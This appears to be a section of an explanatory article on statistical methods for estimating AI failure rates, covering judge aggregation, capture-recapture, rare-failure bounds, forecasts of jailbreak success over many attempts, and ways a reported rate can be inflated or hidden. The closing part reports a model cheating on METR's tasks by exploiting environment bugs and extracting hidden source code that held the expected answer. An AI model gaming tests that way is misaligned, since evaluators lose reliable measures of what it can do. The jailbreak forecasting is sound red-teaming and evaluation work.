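### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

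With three or more judges, evaluators often use an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how reliable each judge is and which responses are failures, using each to improve the other:

1. Give every response a starting probability of being a failure, such as the share of judges that flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels, and use them to calculate the overall failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A response with a probability of 0.7 counts as 70% of a failure and 30% of a non-failure.
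3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability for every response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. The average probability is the estimated failure rate.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the current failure rate is 4.5%, judges A and B have the error rates given above, and judge C has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If A and C flag a response and B does not, a failure would produce this pattern with probability 0.045 × 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.54%. A non-failure would produce it with probability 0.955 × 0.03 × 0.98 × 0.10, or 0.28%. The response is therefore a failure with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or 66%. If A and B had flagged it and C had not, the probability would be 95%, because B raises fewer false alarms than C. A majority vote would label the response a failure in both cases.

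The algorithm can run with only two judges, but the table above shows that two judges on one population provide fewer figures than there are unknowns to estimate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine two language-model classifiers, starting from 400 human labels and adding a prior assumption that the classifiers were usually right. With so few judges, the labels and the assumption can determine much of the answer.

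In recent tests on language-model judges, the algorithm showed little benefit over simpler rules. Kohli ran it on the panel of nine judges described earlier. It was 70.7% accurate on the main data set, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It scored 0.8 points higher than the vote on another data set and about the same on two more. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the main set. The algorithm estimates reliability from agreement, so judges that make the same mistakes look reliable and get more weight.

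Dawid-Skene can also lose its advantage over a plain average when the data set is small. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared ways of combining five judges' quality ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid-Skene scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. With 30 randomly chosen panels and samples of 50, the algorithm did worse than the plain average on all three data sets, partly because a five-point scale requires a table of 25 probabilities for each judge. Pass-or-fail verdicts require only a sensitivity and a specificity, but if failures are rare there may still be too few to estimate sensitivity, since 200 responses with a 4.5% failure rate contain only nine failures.

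One remedy is to model the mistakes that judges share. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) add a term for each pair of judges that measures how much more often the two agree than their individual tendencies imply. The terms can differ between failures and non-failures. With six judges, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries, compared with a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent.

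Those gains required between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled examples per task, and the model has 43 unknowns, compared with 13 in the simpler one. The researchers suggest starting with the simpler model and checking whether judges still agree more than it predicts. The tests measured how well each method labelled or ranked individual items, and doing that well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the overall rate.

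### Counting the failures that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many failures none of the detectors caught. People still have to read the flagged responses and confirm which are real failures, but they don't have to search the rest. Biologists developed the method to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930.

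Suppose detector A finds 60 confirmed failures and detector B finds 50, with 30 in common. B found 30 of A's 60, or half. If B finds half of all failures, its 50 imply that there are 100:

total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 of the estimated 100 failures, which leaves 20 that neither found. The same estimate comes from multiplying the number of failures only A found by the number only B found, then dividing by the number both found, which here gives 30 × 20 / 30 = 20. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this version to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

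Dividing the number of failures each detector found by the estimated total gives its sensitivity, which is 60% for A, 50% for B and 80% for the two together. *Hepatitis A surveillance* does the same for disease reporting, using Chapman's formula, which adjusts for small samples. For the counts from A and B, that formula gives a total of 99 with a 95% interval of 84 to 115, so the detectors could have missed anywhere from about 4 to 35 failures.

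Without the confirmation step, the estimated total would be too high. The detectors' random false alarms rarely coincide, so they would lengthen both lists without adding much overlap.

If both detectors miss the same kinds of failure, the estimated total is too low. Suppose there are another 40 failures in a language that neither detector can handle. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and the detectors missed 60 failures instead of 20.

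Partial blind spots have the same effect. Suppose there are 100 obvious failures, which each detector catches 80% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. Each detector finds 100 failures, 68 of which the other also finds (64 obvious and 4 subtle). The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, instead of 200. The estimate is too low even if the detectors err independently within each kind, because a failure that A finds is more likely to be obvious, so B is more likely to find it too.

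Because language-model judges usually share errors, an evaluator should normally treat a capture-recapture total from them as a minimum. Two detectors that work in different ways, such as a phrase search and a language model, are better than two similar models. A third detector also helps, because an evaluator with only two cannot tell whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason.

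### Planted failures

An evaluator can also measure sensitivity by planting failures. If the evaluator mixes 50 known failures into the responses and the detector flags 40, its sensitivity on them is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69–91%. Planted failures don't measure false alarms, so the evaluator also needs responses known to be harmless.

Sensitivity can vary with the kind of failure. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested a language model on data that people had copied from published studies and in which the researchers had planted several kinds of error. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, one of four passages of unrelated text, and none of the 40 cells whose contents the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a more systematic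 design for scientific manuscripts, with fixed types of error such as reversing a trend or changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place. The average sensitivity across such types depends on how many errors of each type the researchers planted.

Planted failures may also be unlike natural ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested this for written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. They made artificial examples in two ways:

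- **By instruction.** They gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write a justification.
- **By hint.** They took problems that the model had got wrong and added a hint towards the right answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the artificial examples from genuine reasoning, and tested the probes on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If artificial and natural failures produce similar internal activity, a probe trained on one should detect the other.

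The instructed examples were detectable in all seven models tested, but probes trained on them did not reliably recognise the natural failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.43 when the model's answer was wrong and 0.56 when it was right, neither significantly better than chance (0.5). Probes trained on the hinted examples did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on wrong answers, which was significantly above chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, training on hinted mathematics problems did not work, but training on hinted logic problems did in an exploratory test.

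The study used one human-labelled benchmark and simple probes, so it can't show that instructed failures are always poor substitutes for natural ones. It also tested whether training carries over from one kind to the other, not whether a fixed detector is equally sensitive to both. Still, the examples that were easiest to produce and recognise were the worst guide to natural failures, and a detector's success on planted failures can be misleading for the same reason. If the invented detector caught 95% of planted failures but only 85% of natural ones, using the planted figure would give a corrected failure rate of 4.0% instead of 4.5%. Failures taken from past conversations are safer to plant than ones written for the test.

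### Priors and ranges

A Bayesian analysis lets the evaluator use partial knowledge of the detector. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to the combinations of values that make the observed flags more likely, which produces the posterior. Planted failures could inform the prior on sensitivity, and responses that are almost certainly harmless could inform the prior on specificity.

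This makes it possible to analyse designs with more unknowns than figures, including the single detector and models with correlated errors. The estimated rate also can't be negative, and its interval accounts for uncertainty about the detector.

But the data cannot correct a poor prior about something they contain no information on. An evaluator who puts the invented detector's specificity close to 96% would estimate a failure rate of about 3.3%, while one who puts it close to 98% would estimate about 5.7%, and a million more verdicts would not narrow the gap between their estimates.

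Lewis and Torgerson therefore insist that evaluators justify an informative prior with evidence. A vague prior does not help when failures are rare. In one example, they use a prior for specificity with an average of 90% and most of its weight between 66% and 99.7%. With that prior, the invented detector's specificity could be anywhere from the 93.3% minimum to nearly 100%, so the AI's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 8%.

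It is clearer to show how the answer depends on the detector. The table gives the failure rate implied by an apparent rate of 6.7%, using the Rogan-Gladen formula:

| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 85% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity 95%** | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| **Specificity 97%** | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| **Specificity 99%** | 8.3% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

If these error rates cover what is plausible, the evaluator should report a failure rate of 1.9–8.3%, plus sampling error. A single posterior average would hide that most of this range comes from a four-point disagreement about specificity. Readers with better information about the detector can also use the row that matches it. For judges calibrated on one agent and used on another, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a corrected figure only where the calibration covers the new agent and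 the judge is informative, and a set of possible values otherwise.

Even a few labels can narrow the range of possible failure rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labelled sample with many judge verdicts and keeps the judge's error rates within stated bounds.

The difference between two failure rates can be more certain than either rate. If the detector has the same error rates on the teacher and nurse versions, the 4.1-point gap between their apparent failure rates implies a true difference of 4.4 to 6.3 points across the combinations in the table. The nurse version fails more often in every combination, although each version's failure rate remains very uncertain. Both versions could have a true failure rate of 4.5% only if the detector's specificity were about four points lower on the nurse responses.

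## What can be said about failures too rare to have been seen?

Suppose the developer repairs the chatbot from the invented evaluation, and the evaluator tests it again with 200 prompts and ten responses to each. The detector still flags about 60 of the 2,000 responses, because it wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. People read all 60 and find no real failures. The measured failure rate is zero, but a chatbot that failed once in every 10,000 responses would give the same result more than 80% of the time.

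### The rule of three

If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When no failures have been seen, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of responses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 2,000 responses, the limit is about 0.15%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical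 literature to 1975.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The detector in our invented example catches 85% of failures, so if a response fails with probability *p*, the chance that it is a confirmed failure is 0.85 × *p*. The upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of confirmed failures therefore gives an upper bound on *p* of 0.15% / 0.85, or about 0.18%. If the detector cannot recognise some kind of failure, finding no failures puts no bound on how often that kind occurs.

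The protocol for an English coronavirus survey, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, makes the same adjustment. If the test detects 65% of infections, as the protocol assumes, no positives among 476 people in an area would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The rule of three, with the same adjustment, gives 1.0%. The higher figure matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which uses 3.7 in place of 3.

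These calculations leave out specificity because people have read every flag and removed the false alarms. Epidemiologists do the same when they want to show that a disease has disappeared. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, sets specificity to 100% because health workers follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

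### Two hundred prompts or two thousand responses?

The 0.18% bound assumes that the 2,000 responses are independent. If only certain prompts can cause failures, the evaluator has just 200 chances to find a bad prompt, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5% of prompts. The next table shows the bounds when some prompts are bad and the rest never fail. They account for the detector's 85% sensitivity and assume that the detector misses failures at random.

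| How often a bad prompt fails | Upper bound on the share of bad prompts | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Half the time | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| One time in 10 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| One time in 100 | 18% | 0.18% |

Sensitivity hardly affects the first two rows, because the detector is very unlikely to miss every failure when a prompt fails several times. In the last row, a bad prompt usually passes all ten tries, so many such prompts could have gone undetected, but each adds little to the overall rate.

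An evaluator cannot tell from the data which row applies or calculate a design effect, because 2,000 passes contain no information about how failures would cluster. Unless there is outside evidence that failures are spread evenly, 1.5% is the safer bound for requests of this kind. Evidence from the previous version also supports using this bound, since eight prompts accounted for most of its failures.

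Animal-health researchers plan their surveys around this problem, because infected animals cluster in herds. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a survey starts from a "design prevalence", a low infection rate that the survey should be able to detect. The researchers then calculate the chance of at least one positive result if the disease is present at that rate.

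For the chatbot, the evaluator might choose a failure rate of 0.1%. If failures were independent, the probability of detecting at least one in 2,000 responses would be 1 − (1 − 0.00085)²⁰⁰⁰, or 82%. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,500 responses.

Meletis and colleagues distinguish this figure from the probability that the population is free of infection, which also depends on how likely infection was before the survey. Suppose the evaluator thought before the test that the repaired chatbot was equally likely to never fail or to fail 0.1% of the time. After the clean test, the probability that it still fails would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 1), or about 15%. If the evaluator had instead been 90% sure that the repair had not worked, the probability would be about 62%. An upper 95% bound therefore does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it.

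### Small rates at large volumes

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. If users send a million requests of the tested kind each day, a rate of 0.18% would mean about 1,800 failures a day, and a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000. Even a rate of one in a million would produce one failure a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

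To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million independent responses without a failure. With the invented detector, the evaluator would need about 3.5 million, and people would have to read more than 100,000 false alarms. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models receive daily.

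Testing each prompt only a few times can also make many prompts look safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts when it drew three responses to each, but warns that this does not establish reliability in sustained use.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a calibrated lower bound on the number of responses a prompt will produce before the first unsafe one, which a provider could use to set usage limits. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there is a 10% chance of at least one unsafe response in about 105,000, but a sample of ten would almost certainly contain none.

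Researchers can also estimate a tiny probability in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for specific harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method needs a score for how close the model has come to the harmful output. It estimates the chance of reaching the first score level, then the chance of reaching each later level from the one before, and multiplies these chances. For example, five stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 100,000, and each stage is common enough to measure.

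### From 100 tries to 1,000

When some attempts do fail, an evaluator can try to forecast the result of many more. Feng and colleagues, in the study of repeated jailbreak attempts mentioned earlier, assume that the per-prompt probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose height at *p* is proportional to

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

The average failure probability is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, many prompts have probabilities close to zero. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average is 9%, but about 30% of prompts fail less than once in 100 tries and 12% fail less than once in 1,000.

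To choose α and β, the evaluator sends each prompt *n* times and counts its failures, *c*. Under the model, the probability of that count is

C(*n*, *c*) × B(*c* + α, *n* − *c* + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the prompts and picks the α and β that make the product largest. This Beta-binomial fit allows for chance in the counts, so it does not treat a prompt with no failures in ten tries as one that can never fail.

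The chance that a random prompt passes all *N* tries is then a product of *N* fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that a prompt passes its next try, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. In the example the fractions start at 4/4.4, or 91%, and reach 13/13.4, or 97%, by the tenth try. They rise because the prompts that have survived so far are mostly the safer ones. Subtracting the product from one gives the any-of-*N* rate:

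| Tries per prompt | Any-of-*N* rate, Beta model | Any-of-*N* rate if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | above 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

For large *N*, the share of prompts that have never failed roughly follows a power law, proportional to *N*^(−α). Here the share is about 1.69 × *N*^(−0.4). Each tenfold increase in tries reduces it to about 40% of its previous value, from 26% at 100 tries to 11% at 1,000 and 4% at 10,000. The exact product is better for small *N*, where the approximation is poor. At ten tries, the approximation gives an any-of-*N* rate of 33%, while the exact product gives 41%.

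If the evaluator already has a measured any-of-*n* rate, the power law can start from that instead:

forecast = 1 − (1 − measured any-of-*n* rate) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this version on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts at each request for each of the 12 combinations, then used only 100 of each 10,000 to forecast the any-of-1,000 rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to both the abstract and the 12 results in the paper's table, although the introduction gives 1.25. Putting each request's observed success share straight into the any-of-*k* formula, the shortcut an earlier section warned about, gave an average error of 12.04 points.

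The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 cases, by as much as six points. Several of the true rates were above 97%, which left little room for error. The errors look larger when measured by the share of requests that remained unbroken. In one case, 7.4% of requests remained unbroken after 1,000 attempts, while the forecast was 10.6%, about 40% too high.

The fitted values help explain why Augmentation overtook ADV-LLM as the number of tries grew. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM had an average success probability of about 27% and an α of 0.16. Augmentation averaged only 15%, but its α was 0.37. Once the number of tries is large, each tenfold increase leaves 69% of the remaining requests unbroken under ADV-LLM and 43% under Augmentation. The fitted curves cross at around ten tries, and by 1,000 tries the measured success rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for Augmentation.

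The model can also estimate how many tries an attacker would need. For a 95% success rate, forecasts based on 200 tries per request were 466 in a case where the true number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

With a fixed number of attempts, trying new prompts usually gives a better estimate of the mean rate than repeating old ones, but estimating α requires both. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts.

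### The prompts that have not failed yet

At large *N*, almost every prompt with a sizeable failure probability has already failed. Any further rise in the any-of-*N* rate comes from the remaining prompts, whose failure probabilities are close to zero. A test with few tries per prompt gives very little information about them.

In the original invented evaluation, the any-of-1,000 rate is about 9% if the 182 prompts that passed all ten tries can never fail, and about 67% if each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each try. In the second case, those prompts would still pass all 1,820 tries about one time in six, so the data cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. A Beta fit would give a single forecast between or near these figures, because it assumes that a smooth curve connects the observed failures to the prompts with failure rates near zero.

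Feng and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether the Beta distribution fitted their data. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, two failed and one was marginal. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with probabilities near 0 or 1, and the marginal one produced the six-point error. Passing such a test at 100 tries is only indirect evidence about requests that would need thousands of tries.

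The basic Beta model also implies that every prompt eventually fails, so its forecast approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of prompts never fails, which keeps the forecast below 100%. That share is hard to estimate because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries has a 99% chance of showing no failures in 100.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show more generally that the safest prompts determine the shape of the curve. They consider the probability that a response to each prompt is safe, and call the highest value that this probability approaches *p̂*. Under a mild assumption about how many prompts lie near that limit, the share that survives *k* tries is eventually proportional to

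*p̂*ᵏ × *k*^(−ν)

where ν is larger when fewer prompts lie near the limit. If some prompts come arbitrarily close to never failing, *p̂* is 1 and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompts fail 1% of the time, *p̂* is 0.99, and the first factor shrinks to 37% at 100 tries and 0.004% at 1,000. The share of surviving prompts then falls exponentially.

Ten tries would barely distinguish these cases, because a 1% chance of failure per try leaves a 90% chance of seeing no failures in ten (0.99¹⁰). In the Beta example, adding a separate 1% chance of failure to every response would raise the any-of-10 rate only from 41% to 46%, but it would raise the any-of-100 rate from 74% to 90%.

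Halder and colleagues found signs of both patterns in real models. Without a jailbreak, success rates followed the slower power law, but under strong attacks on mid-sized models such as Llama-3-8B, they rose closer to exponentially. A power law fitted to results without a jailbreak can therefore badly underestimate the success rate under attack. However, the experiments used universal or automatically generated attack strings on open-weight models, and a small language model judged the responses.

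### A forecast of flags

The forecasts above use the detector's verdicts, so the fitted probability for each prompt is its chance of being flagged. If the false-alarm rate is constant, the share of prompts with no flags must eventually fall exponentially as the number of tries grows, so any accurate forecast of the share flagged approaches 100%.

Suppose a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. In the example with α = 0.4, it would flag 96% of prompts at least once in 1,000 tries, while only 89% would actually fail at least once. In 10,000 tries, it would flag practically 100%, while 96% would actually fail. Capping the forecast at the share of prompts that can fail would not help, because every prompt can be flagged. False alarms could also produce an exponential curve like the one Halder and colleagues observed, so the curve's shape alone does not show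 that even the safest prompts sometimes fail.

Feng and colleagues also used judge verdicts for the 10,000 attempts that served as ground truth, so their test shows that the method can forecast what a judge will flag. On Llama-3.1-8B under Augmentation, the any-of-1,000 rates were 98% with one judge and 88% with the other, a larger gap than the forecast error for either judge.

The evaluator should therefore fit the model to failures that people have confirmed. Missed failures matter much less than false alarms. If the detector misses 15% of failures at random, 1,000 tries yield about as many confirmed failures, on average, as 850 tries would with a perfect detector. In the example, this lowers the forecast only from 89.4% to 88.6%.

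### Forecasting the worst new prompt

A provider may care more about failures across many different users than about failures when one person repeats a request. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast what happens when a model receives many new prompts from the same source. Their method relies on the prompts most likely to cause a failure on a single try.

One method estimates the failure probability *p* of each prompt in a small sample and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that above some score, the logarithm of the share of prompts exceeding a given score should decrease in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

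For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The straight line implies that it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the method would forecast a probability of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

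Jones and colleagues also use the extended line to forecast the share of prompts with a failure probability above a chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* new prompts once. If the prompts have failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which can be high even if no single prompt has a high failure probability.

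They tested the method on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, failure meant producing one specific piece of text, whose probability they could read directly from the model. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

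The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

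Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which they sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. A prompt with no failures in its sample has an estimated probability of zero and therefore no usable score. The clean test of the repaired chatbot could not support a forecast, because none of its 200 prompts would have a usable score. Fitting a Beta distribution to the same results would give an estimated failure rate of zero.

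Most of the risk of a wrong forecast comes from two assumptions. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the straight line has to continue as far as the forecast goes, which it does not do for several common distributions, and the sample has to include the kinds of task with the highest scores. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 new prompts would contain about ten. A line fitted to a sample with none describes only the other prompts, so the forecast can be far too low. In one of the paper's tests on natural prompts, the highest scores were above the fitted line.

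A successful test on held-out prompts may not expose this weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, randomly split the 7,725 prompts into 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, and made reliable forecasts. If the split ignored which request a paraphrase came from, nearly every request would have appeared in both sets, so the test would have contained almost no new kinds of request. The test set was also only a little more than twice the size of the estimation set.

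Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, but always drew the sampled prompts and the larger set from the same source. In actual use, though, people can change what they ask, and attackers can adapt to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from actual use, which would help detect such changes and reduce the extrapolation needed.

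## How can a failure rate be inflated or hidden?

The formulas so far treat the evaluator's design as fixed. In practice, the evaluator chooses the prompts, the rule and the detector, and often makes or revises those choices after seeing some results. Most of the choices in the table have a legitimate use, but they change the rate whether or not anyone intends it. The table starts from the apparent rate of 6.7% for choices that concern flags, and from the true rate of 4.5% for choices that concern failures.

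| Choice in the invented evaluation | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Report any-of-10 flags | 6.7% | 32% |
| Report all-of-10 flags | 6.7% | 1% |
| Switch to a detector with 99% specificity | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Keep only the prompts that failed at least once | 4.5% | 50% |
| Stop at the first failure, then pool all responses | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Stop at the first failure, then average over prompts | 4.5% | 5.5% |
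| Drop 60 responses that hit a length limit | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Count only the failures that the detector caught | 4.5% | 3.9% |

### Choices made after seeing the results

The 32% and the 1% are both correct summaries of the same 2,000 verdicts, so an evaluator who looks at the results before picking a rule can publish almost any figure between them. Raising *k* increases an any-of-*k* rate and decreases an all-of-*k* rate. If the detector gives scores, lowering the flagging threshold raises the apparent rate, because the detector then catches more failures and produces more false alarms.

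The same freedom can decide which method wins a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods, DeepInception and Rewriting, on 50 requests to the model Vicuna. In their first set-up, Rewriting won by 64% to 32%. They then gave DeepInception more tries and Rewriting fewer, so that each had at most five responses per request, and DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The change also altered how Rewriting searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. They published both results, but a team could have made either method look better by publishing only one.

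Significance tests don't protect against this. If two chatbots are equally safe and an evaluator compares them in ten independent ways, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is 40%. Ten analyses of the same responses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

Keeping only the prompts that failed once is a sensible way to build a hard test set, but the failure rate on that set doesn't estimate the rate for requests in general. In the invented evaluation, this selection leaves 18 prompts with 90 failures in 180 responses, a rate of 50%. Comparing chatbots on these prompts is also unfair to the one used to select them, since another chatbot with different weak spots would do better.

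This selection also makes a useless repair look effective. Suppose each of the ten prompts that failed once has a 10% failure probability. If the developer changes nothing and sends all 18 prompts once more, about nine will pass. Some of the contradictions between paired questions in an earlier section disappeared on retest for the same reason. Selection can also lower the failure rate. An evaluator who removes prompts as "ambiguous" only when the model fails on them will remove some real failures.

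Stopping at the first failure saves money and leaves the any-of-10 rate at 9%, but it makes the pooled mean failure rate too low. The eight prompts that always fail would get one response each instead of ten, so the pooled data would contain 18 failures in about 1,880 responses, or 1.0%. Averaging each prompt's failure share instead overestimates the mean, because a prompt that happens to fail on its first try gets a share of 100%.

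When the detector makes mistakes, the stopping rule also affects what anyone can check later. For a prompt with one real failure in ten, the invented detector would stop on a false alarm before reaching that failure about one time in eight, and a person who read the saved responses would find nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about a second detector, which can judge only the responses that the first one allowed the system to produce.

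Changing detectors between two versions of a chatbot can make the newer version look better when it isn't. If the detector's specificity rises from 97% to 99%, the apparent failure rate falls from 6.7% to 4.8% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Running both detectors on the saved responses of both versions separates the effect of the new detector from any change in the chatbot. Keeping a detector's written instructions the same doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues gave the StrongREJECT judge's scoring criteria to a different model, Qwen3-30B, and warn that the original accuracy checks don't apply to the new judge.

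They also used Qwen3-30B in two of the jailbreak methods it later judged. A search guided by a judge may find outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes, which would inflate the rate. Their results show no obvious sign of this. PAIR, whose search Qwen3-30B guided directly, succeeded on 21% of requests according to Qwen3-30B and on 46% according to a separate classifier. But the two detectors disagree for many other reasons, so these figures don't rule out inflation.

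An evaluator can also report a lower bound as an estimate, for example by giving the 3.9% of responses with confirmed failures as the failure rate. In a comparison between systems, this favours the one whose failures the detector misses more often.

### Runs that the evaluator leaves out

Suppose a length limit cuts off 60 of the 2,000 responses, and 40 of these are failures, because harmful instructions tend to run longer than refusals. Dropping all 60 leaves 50 failures in 1,940 responses, or 2.6%. Readers can work out limits on the rate for all 2,000 responses (2.5% if none of the 60 were failures, 5.5% if all were) only if the evaluator reports how many were dropped.

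METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into a much larger version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how it treated those runs:

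| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent tries a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs with cheating. Its failure rate is 70% if the runs with cheating count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 30% if they count as successes. Other mixes of runs give different rates but the same order.

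Discarding runs is neutral only if they would otherwise have gone like the rest. In METR's case, it also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. The remaining runs provide little evidence about tasks of that length, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. The first is closer to what most people mean by ability, but it relies on METR detecting cheating correctly. Undetected cheating counts as honest success and lengthens the time horizon, while false accusations shorten it.

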